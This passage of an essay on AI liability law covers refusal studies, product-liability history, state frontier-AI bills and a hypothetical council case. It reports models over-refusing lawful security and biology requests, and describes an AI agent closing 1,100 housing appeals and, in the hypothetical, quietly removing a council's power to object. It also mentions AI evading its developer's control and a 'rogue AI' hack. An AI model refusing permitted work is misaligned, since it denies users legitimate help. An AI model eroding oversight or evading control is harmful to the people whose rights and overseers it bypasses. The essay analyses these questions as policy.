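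*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models from 2024 responded to 2,390 real requests from a computer security competition in which students defend live networks against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 21.8% of those in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. Removing those statements from the same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. A legal defence that depends on users explaining their purpose may therefore not help honest users much if models treat the explanation as a trick.

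Newer models have largely stopped refusing requests that are easy to recognise as harmless. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a harder set called FalseReject, the rates were 15.2% to 45.2%. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, found in October 2025 that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had become more willing to discuss lawful but controversial subjects.

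These studies show that models refuse a good deal of lawful work, but not that liability is the reason. American companies are subject to much the same law, yet their models refused between 0% and 76.6% of the harmless biology requests, so company policy evidently matters a great deal. Liability could still influence that policy, and the best test would be to compare refusals before and after a change in the law. This comparison would be difficult with a state law such as California's AB 316, because companies tend to offer the same model nationwide, leaving no unaffected group.

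### The bookseller and the stalker

American courts have worried about this kind of caution for decades. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith v. California* (1959) concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, even if the bookseller didn't know what was in it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, Eleazer Smith, 72, received a 30-day jail sentence for selling *Sweeter Than Life*, a pulp novel he had never read.

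The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It reasoned that a bookseller who could be jailed for selling an obscene book he had not read would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books as well as obscene ones. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court conceded that any obscenity law will cause "some tendency to self-censorship", but it objected to a law that required no mental element at all. It left open whether a state could require a bookseller to investigate, or to explain why he had not, which would resemble a due-diligence defence.

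In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court required proof of at least recklessness. It considered requiring purpose or knowledge, but thought recklessness left enough room for lawful speech without making real threats too hard to prosecute.

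The required level of fault can be lower when only money is at stake. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court let states make publishers pay private people for careless defamation, but not for defamation where the publisher was not at fault.

Smith's case is the better guide for AI companies, because he had no message of his own in a book he hadn't read. The Court was protecting the public's access to books, and a chatbot's users have a similar interest in its answers. Whether the First Amendment protects those answers remains unsettled. If it does, a state would have trouble jailing people for a chatbot's answers without proving some mental element. The protection would be much weaker for the system that closed 1,100 appeals, because closing an appeal is a decision about somebody's rights, and using software to carry it out does not make it speech under the law.

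### When DuPont stopped selling

The best evidence that liability can halt useful work comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break up inside patients, and in June 1990 Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each joint.

DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. It had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the joints. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and other large suppliers followed. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

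To measure changes in invention, Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants because those products' failures could themselves have discouraged inventors. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices.

The loss of suppliers seems to be a large part of the explanation. Foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy materials abroad, cut back less than American ones. Hospital records show no significant drop in demand for implant operations. DuPont did not cut back on inventing new polymers, because implants were a small part of its business. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at at least $4.1 billion a year, though this figure does not fully subtract the benefit of having fewer faulty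 ones.

In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing, testing or making the implant and their material was not defective. Implant patenting recovered gradually over the next four to five years. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also found other suppliers and offered them better protection against lawsuits. Patenting did not rise above its old level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that some inventions never happened.

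An AI developer could find itself in DuPont's position. If housing offices account for 1% of its revenue but most of its lawsuits, it may stop serving them, and the small companies that build housing software on its model will have to find a different model. A similar exemption could protect developers that sell a general-purpose model and take no part in a public body's system, while the deployer stays liable.

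The comparison is limited because the law already gave DuPont a good defence, so the study is evidence about the cost and uncertainty of lawsuits more than about the effects of strict liability. DuPont also supplied an inert material and had little idea how implant makers would use it. An AI model does much of the work itself, and its developer may have seen it close the slowest cases in tests, which would weaken the developer's claim to an exemption.

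Implants may also be an unusually bad case. Galasso and Luo note that the two earlier large studies found, on average, more research or patenting where liability was higher, since companies facing lawsuits have a reason to invent safer products. Their own later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Firms facing mass lawsuits introduced about 40% fewer new products in the categories concerned while the litigation lasted, typically seven years. But the decline then ended, patenting never fell, and devices introduced after the lawsuits had fewer and less severe reported problems.

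### Insurance, small firms and free models

Insurance can soften strict liability by replacing the risk of a rare, ruinous loss with a regular premium. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100 million claim. An insurer could cover that risk for a little over $100,000 a year, and the start-up could decide whether its product was worth the premium.

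Without insurance, strict liability can deter some small firms too much and others hardly at all. A cautious founder may abandon a good product, while a less cautious one may carry on because the company can lose at most $5 million, so its expected loss is only $5,000 a year. Victims would bear the losses above $5 million.

Insurance against AI claims may be getting harder to find. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI claims from general business policies. The wording is optional, so its effect depends on how many insurers adopt it and whether others sell separate AI cover. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that the availability of insurance should inform how much AI liability is reasonable. They would apply negligence, product liability or strict liability depending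 on how the AI is used.

The implant study suggests that scarce cover hurts firms of all sizes, but the largest less. Suppliers that stayed in the market often required customers to promise to pay any legal claims and to prove they had enough insurance or assets to do so. Patenting fell among firms of every size, but it fell less among the six largest, which could better afford these terms.

Open-weight developers, who publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run it, are even more exposed to liability. Many charge nothing for the model, so almost any expected damages would exceed what they earn from it, however useful it is to others. They also cannot see what people do with a copy or take it back. That is a reason to worry that liability would deter them from publishing models, but also to expect more harm if a model is dangerous. An exemption would make the most sense for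 models whose developers had tested them and published the results.

### Dean Ball's criticism

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks broad liability could halt the dynamism of American software. He points out that many innovative industries, including vaccines, rocket launches and social media, developed with some protection from lawsuits. Software has had informal protection, because its makers disclaim liability in contracts and courts have mostly let them. Judges could remove that protection from AI without a legislative vote.

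Ball makes a fair point about what protection can allow, but the list does not show that protection caused the innovation. Legislators may have protected those industries because they already looked promising, and the list leaves out industries that innovated without protection.

Ball doubts that AI companies can or should keep the present arrangement forever, and suggests several replacements. Companies could accept a regulator, or follow agreed best practices, in return for protection from lawsuits. AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risks of each use between developer and customer. For catastrophes, where Ball thinks liability gives companies only a weak reason to take precautions, the industry could pool its insurance as nuclear power companies do.

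A reader replied that contracts do not settle what happens when a careless developer injures somebody who never signed one. If the victim cannot sue, the law still places the loss on someone, and that is the person least able to prevent the accident. Ball's contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but the companies would write those terms themselves. This objection is especially strong for conduct that erodes human control. A city and its vendor might both be happy with a contract for software whose decisions nobody can appeal, and the applicants would have no say in the contract.

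Ball's suggestion of a safe harbour based on best practices is more useful here. It would reward an office that kept trained reviewers and tested whether they could reverse decisions, and the office would know in advance what to do.

### Negligence can deter too

A fault requirement can also deter useful work, though critics of strict liability sometimes write as if it would solve the problem. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* objects that the AI LEAD Act, which makes developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, would lead companies to spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools. A vague standard of care can have that effect. If a developer cannot tell whether a jury will expect three months of testing or nine, it may test for a year or keep the product off the market. Strict liability at least avoids that uncertainty.

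LawAI defends liability by arguing that it uses what companies already know about their own systems, so governments do not have to write detailed rules. Defenders can also reply that the law is meant to deter some uses, including the comment service, which ought to close. This reply is weaker for services like the tenants' one, which mostly benefit people who do not pay for them. For this reason, *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes blanket strict liability for AI harms.

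### Damages, fines and prison

How much strict liability deters useful work also depends on the penalty. Damages roughly match the harm, and a company can often insure against them or raise its prices to cover them. If an activity earns more than it costs in damages, the company can pay them and continue.

A fine may be unrelated to the harm. At $10,000 for each of the 1,100 closed appeals, the contractor would owe $11 million, even if most applicants would have lost anyway. A company that faces fines on that scale may turn down work that does more good than harm. Legislators can limit the problem by tying the fine to the harm or the company's revenue, or by allowing a due-diligence defence.

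Prison has the strongest effect because it falls on a person. Suppose a manager must decide whether to approve the tenants' appeals service. The company would earn $3 million from it, but she would get nothing extra. Even a small chance of prison gives her a good reason to say no, and neither insurance nor a subsidy to her employer would spare her the sentence. If she could go to prison without having been careless, she could protect herself only by refusing to approve anything that might go wrong.

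She would have much less to fear from the narrower rule against final AI decisions that nobody can reopen. The appeals service makes no final decisions, so she could approve it whatever the penalty.

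## How would different definitions decide the same case?

A rule about final decisions avoids most questions about the manager's state of mind. Legislators who wanted to cover the worst acts of advanced AI models have instead tried to avoid such questions by describing what a system did and asking whether it would be a crime "if committed by a human".

### Crimes by an imagined human

California's legislature used this comparison in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Senate committee analysis, an early version covered models capable of doing at least $500 million of damage through conduct "that would be criminal if done by a human". The state then passed a milder law, SB 53, which Goodwin (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country.

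*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to a very large loss in a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first two are giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction and evading the control of its developer or user. The third is acting without meaningful human oversight and either carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

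New York's original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, used a broader comparison that included any crime in the state's penal law requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The governor then negotiated changes, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, kept the older New York approach and widened it to include ordinary negligence.

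| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the imagined human must have committed | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | The same | Any offence requiring "intent, recklessness, or negligence", or helping with one |
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses | The same | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property losses |
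| What the definition is for | Deciding which risks developers must plan for and report | The same | Deciding when developers are protected from liability |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Stalled in committee in May 2026 |

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which its governor signed in July. The new law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard.

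The thresholds in SB 53 leave out a great deal. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. The attack involved two of the three kinds of conduct on the law's list but fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

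### A shield for careless developers

Under section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a transparency report and had published and followed a safety protocol. The publication and protocol requirements would not apply if the developer did not reasonably foresee that the model differed materially from one it had already evaluated.

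Under Illinois's SB3444, a merely negligent developer would owe nothing, although the Hawley-Murphy bill in Congress could expose the same developer to prosecution. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the Illinois bill, which OpenAI backed, took a markedly weak approach to corporate liability and was unlikely to pass. The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that it went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May.

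The shield would have applied only to harms above the threshold, so a careless developer whose model killed 99 people could have had to compensate their families, but if the model killed 100, the developer might have owed nothing. Unless a weapon of mass destruction was involved, the developer would have been shielded only if its model had done something that would be a crime for a person. In a reversal of the usual arguments, the developer's lawyers would have had to argue that the model's conduct met that test, while the victims' lawyers argued that it was an innocent mistake.

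### What is the imagined human thinking?

Suppose an AI agent that handles payments for several pension funds transfers $1.2 billion to a company that isn't entitled to it. A person who knowingly did the same would be a thief. A person who did it because they had misread the contract would not be, just as Morissette was not a thief if he thought the bomb casings were abandoned. SB 53 has a court imagine a person making the transfers, but it does not specify what that person knows or wants.

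The court could give the imagined person the agent's aims and beliefs, but it would then have to decide what those were, which the comparison seemed to avoid. Mukherjee and Chang hold that an AI system can perform a criminal act but cannot have a guilty mind, and on that view the court has no guilty mind to give the imagined person. The court could instead imagine a typical fraudster or an honest clerk, but that choice would assume the answer, because the transfers would always be theft for the fraudster and never for the clerk.

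The circularity is worst for crimes such as murder and theft, which usually depend on what the person wanted or knew. It is much weaker for negligence, because a court can compare the agent's conduct with that of a careful person without determining anyone's mental state. SB 53's provisions on cyberattacks and on evading control avoid the problem because they don't require imagining that a human committed the act.

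A reader of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the original RAISE Act commented that the drafters seemed to mean that nobody should escape liability by letting an AI system commit the crime. That is a plausible account of their aim, but it gives a court no way to tell a theft from a mistake.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a bill that covers civil claims, provides a test for an AI system's state of mind. A court would ask what state of mind a natural person would have had if they had acted as the system did in similar circumstances. It would presume that the system had the same state of mind unless the evidence showed otherwise. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states.

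The agent permanently closed 1,100 housing appeals from people who had appealed before. A clerk who did that would almost certainly have meant to shut them out, so a court would presume that the agent did too. The developer could try to rebut that presumption by rerunning the task and showing that the agent closed any slow case just as readily, whoever had filed it.

The industry group TechNet (2026) told Rhode Island legislators that the presumption "improperly anthropomorphizes AI systems" and would make intentional wrongs far easier to prove. The first complaint is weak because courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds either. The second is more serious. People's conduct is good evidence of what they were thinking because they have roughly similar abilities, and a clerk who has read 1,100 letters knows what is in them. AI systems sometimes fail in ways that no person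 would, so a court applying the presumption could treat a bizarre error as a deliberate wrong. That may be acceptable when a developer has to compensate somebody, but it would be a poor basis for sending anyone to prison.

### A council that can no longer block decisions

The comparison with a human is of no use if the human would be innocent. Consider an invented region with an elected council of 21 members and a chief officer who runs the administration. The council has 30 days to object to any decision before it becomes final, and it meets every 14 days. Over six months the chief officer gives an AI agent forty tasks, all of them lawful. They fall into four groups:

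- The agent rewrites the delegation rules. The new rules cut the objection period to 15 days and allow only the chief officer to propose changes to procedure. The council approves them as part of a 90-page package.
- It moves the council's votes to a single meeting every 28 days.
- It automates approvals. The software now announces each decision the day after a council meeting, and the decision becomes final when the objection period ends.
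- It ranks staff for reassignment by how many files they close. The three at the bottom, who used to brief councillors on pending decisions, move to other departments.

| Objection period | Time between meetings | Next meeting after a decision comes out | Can the council object in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 13 days later | Yes |
| 15 days | 14 days | 13 days later | Yes |
| 30 days | 28 days | 27 days later | Yes |
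| 15 days | 28 days | 27 days later | No |

Neither the shorter period nor the longer gap would by itself have kept the council from acting in time. In the seventh month, the council votes 17 to 4 against selling a bus depot, then learns that the sale became final 12 days earlier. It could have called a special meeting, but nobody was left to warn it that it needed one.

SB 53 does not cover this case. Nobody has died, the losses are far below $1 billion, and the agent did what its user asked, so it did not evade her control. A human assistant who carried out the forty tasks would not have committed a crime.

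The result under other definitions depends on what each party wanted and knew. In the first version of the case, the chief officer wants to stop the council from interfering. She has told her deputy this in writing but has never told the agent.

A contractor runs the agent for the region and allowed it to change the approval settings. In the fourth month, the agent's activity summary showed that the objection period was now shorter than the gap between meetings. The contractor's account manager read this, realised the council might miss its chance to object, and did nothing because the client was happy.

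The developer sold a general-purpose model and has never heard of the region. It tested the model for hacking and weapons, but not for whether the model would detect that a series of lawful tasks was removing somebody's power to object.

| What the law requires | Chief officer (user) | Contractor (deployer) | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Liable. She wanted the council powerless, and her messages prove it. | Not liable. It wanted to keep a client. | Not liable. It had no aim concerning the council. |
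| Knowledge | Liable. Proof of purpose is enough. | Not liable. The manager saw a risk but was not practically certain of the result. | Not liable. It didn't know the region was using its model. |
| Recklessness | Liable, for the same reason. | Probably liable. The manager understood the warning and ignored it. | Not liable. Nobody there had thought of the risk. |
| Negligence | Liable, for the same reason. | Liable. A careful contractor would have told the council or restricted the agent. | Uncertain. It depends on whether a reasonable developer would have run such a test. |
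| Effect alone | Liable. She ordered the changes. | Liable. Its agent made them. | Liable only if the definition extends to whoever made the model. |

Every rule covers the chief officer in this version, so the choice between them matters mainly for the two companies. But her liability under the rule in the first row depends on her messages to her deputy. Without those messages, a prosecutor would have only forty ordinary work requests and her claim that she was modernising the region.

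### The efficient official and the ten departments

In the second version she is telling the truth. Decisions used to take three months, and she wanted them in two weeks. She never compared the objection period with the new calendar.

She is no longer liable under a purpose rule, and she neither knew what would happen nor consciously disregarded the risk. A prosecutor might suspect willful blindness if she had told her lawyers not to check the calendar, but she did not think of checking it. Somebody who changes both the deadline for objections and the meeting dates ought to compare them, so she may well have been negligent, though perhaps not grossly enough for a criminal conviction.

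The contractor's position hardly changes, because its account manager ignored the same warning. If the contractor could be liable only as an accomplice, it would escape liability because its client turned out to be well-meaning. This is a reason to give deployers duties of their own.

In the third version, nobody directs the forty tasks. Ten departments ask for four each, and none knows what the others have asked for. The legal department shortens the objection period to match a neighbouring region's, a clerk spaces out the meetings to save on catering, the finance department automates approvals, and the personnel department ranks the staff.

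| What the law requires | She wanted the council powerless | She wanted only speed | Nobody directed the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Chief officer | Nobody | Nobody |
| Knowledge | Chief officer | Nobody | Nobody |
| Recklessness | Chief officer, contractor | Contractor | Contractor |
| Negligence | Chief officer, contractor, perhaps the developer | The same, though the chief officer has a better defence | Contractor, perhaps the developer and the region |
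| Effect alone | Chief officer and contractor, perhaps the developer | The same | The contractor and several departments, including the clerk who saved on catering |

The last entry shows how harsh a pure effect rule can be. The clerk did nothing that anyone would call wrong, but she is fully a cause of the loss, because a council that still met every 14 days could have objected in time. When 1,000 deployers drop human review, by contrast, each can say that its own choice made no difference.

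A court could treat the region as knowing everything its departments knew, even though nobody there had put the facts together. The contractor's manager had seen the two most important facts in one summary. Of everyone in this version of the case, he is the easiest to blame and was the best placed to prevent the loss.

### A graded draft

Instead of choosing one row, a legislature could define the covered conduct by its effect and let the level of fault decide the penalty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests dividing the duties by role. Developers would have to ensure that agents follow the law, deployers would be strictly liable if agents break it, and users would have to avoid illegal agents. That could work well for theft or hacking, but it would not help in the council's case, because an agent that refuses illegal orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, could still carry out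 all forty tasks.

A graded statute might cover any public body, or company working for one, whose use of an AI system leaves people or their elected representatives without a working means to block, contest or reverse a public decision. A means would count as working only if somebody had the authority, information and time to use it. Penalties would rise with the degree of fault.

| What has to be shown | Consequence | In the council case |
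|---|---|---|
| The effect | An order to correct it | The region restores a workable objection period in all three versions |
| The effect, with negligence | Damages for anyone with a measurable loss | A bus company that lost its lease on the depot could claim from the region or the contractor |
| The effect, with recklessness | A fine | The contractor pays in all three versions |
| The effect, with the purpose of causing it by deceiving or bypassing those entitled to decide | Prison | Only the chief officer in the first version |

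The due-diligence defence matters mainly in the second row. Once a claimant had proved the effect and the loss, the defendant would have to prove that it took reasonable care. The region could show, for example, that someone checked every month whether the council could still stop a decision. The defence would not block a correction order, because the council needs its powers back however careful everyone was. It would add little in the last two rows, because prosecutors would have to prove the mental element, and anyone proved reckless has not taken reasonable care.

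The most troubling objection is that a correction order would be undemocratic, because it would let an unelected regulator or judge overrule the council's vote for the new delegation rules. Every council delegates something, and it is hard to say how much is too much. If the software announced decisions evenly through the month, those from 13 of every 28 days, or about 46%, would still become final before the next meeting. A court would have to decide whether a council that can block only the other 54% has a working means of objecting. The draft could reduce the democratic objection by limiting the order to restoring the council's old powers. The council could then give them up again in an open vote on a motion that stated the effect. Somebody would still have to choose what share of decisions a council must be able to block.

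The draft also has no separate penalty for knowledge. A chief officer who was practically certain that the council would lose its power, and went ahead because she wanted speed, would face only a fine. Many people would think she deserved worse. But a rule that allowed prison for knowledge alone would also cover the councillors who ignored their consultant's warning about housing appeals, even though they decided openly and answer to voters. A drafter could allow prison for knowledge only when officials conceal what they know from the people entitled to decide.

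When a public body pays fines or damages, the money comes from the residents who lost control. It would make more sense to fine contractors and culpable individuals, and to rely on orders against the region itself.

TechNet's objections to the Rhode Island bill partly apply here. The bill makes developers liable however careful they were, unless the system itself met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. TechNet argued that no such standard exists for a general-purpose model, and that open-ended liability is hard to predict or insure against. There is also no established standard of care for protecting a council's powers, but a regulator could set a simple one by requiring the region to send a dummy decision through the system each month and check whether the council could stop it.

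TechNet also warned that developers who release open models could be liable for uses they don't control. The previous year's version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), was narrower because it covered only very large models and only injuries to people who weren't using them. The graded draft would be safer if it excluded developers who had not supplied a system for public decisions.

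None of this helps if the person who has escaped public control also controls the regulator. Councillors would need the right to go to court themselves, and the court would have to act before the next few hundred decisions became final.

### The same definition as a design rule

A definition can also govern how developers train and test their models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already work roughly this way. A developer has to plan for thefts by its models before any theft happens, so nobody needs to settle what the model in a hypothetical theft was thinking. The circularity therefore matters much less than it would at a trial.

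Legislators could add the loss of public control to the risks these plans must cover. They would have to drop the casualty threshold and the words "single incident", since nobody was hurt and the council lost its power through several changes. Enforcement would not require proving anyone's guilt. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer that doesn't follow its own published plan, and up to $3 million for later violations. From 2028, Illinois will also require independent auditors to check large developers' compliance every year.

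A developer could turn the council case into a test by giving the model the forty tasks and checking whether it warned anyone before the last harmful change. The developer would also run a control version in which the objection period always lasted until the next meeting. Unlike a court, the testers would know what the chief officer wanted, because they had written her part, so they could check whether the model judged her correctly.

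The control version matters because false alarms can far outnumber justified warnings. Suppose a model warns in 90% of the cases where a council would lose its power and in 40% of the harmless ones. If 10 of every 1,000 real projects would cause such a loss, the model will give 9 justified warnings and 396 unjustified ones, and officials will soon stop reading the warnings.

A model needs far less evidence to ask what a user's work is for than a court needs, and the 24% chance in the example of the five innocent requests is enough. But it still has to judge what the user is probably trying to do, because the same request can call for different responses and the user rarely explains why she is making it. If the model considered only the effect, it would obstruct a council that had openly voted to delegate its powers. It can't ignore the effect either, because it would then help the efficient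 chief officer with all forty tasks.

The agent could learn something about the chief officer's intent by offering an alternative. When she asks for a 15-day objection period, it could point out that the council will no longer meet in time to object, and suggest adding a short online vote within those 15 days. Decisions would be just as fast and the council would keep its veto. An official who wants only speed has little reason to refuse, but one who wants the council out of the way probably would, because the veto would remain. This is close to Ward and colleagues' test of intention, applied to the user. It isn't conclusive, because an honest official may think online votes are insecure, and a dishonest one may accept the suggestion and then make the original change by hand.

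The third version has no hidden aim to detect. Each department has a good reason for its request, and the agent may handle these requests in separate accounts with no shared memory. Linking everyone's requests would bring back the privacy problems of monitoring. A less intrusive design would have the agent check each proposed change against the region's current rules, which are public. The clerk's request to space out the meetings would then trigger a warning because the objection period was already shorter, regardless of who had shortened it.

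The design also has to specify who gets the warning. In the first version, a warning sent only to the user would go to the person who wants the council powerless. The summary in the fourth month contained what the council needed to know, but only the contractor read it. If the agent had also sent the councillors the part about the objection period, they could have acted before the bus depot was sold.
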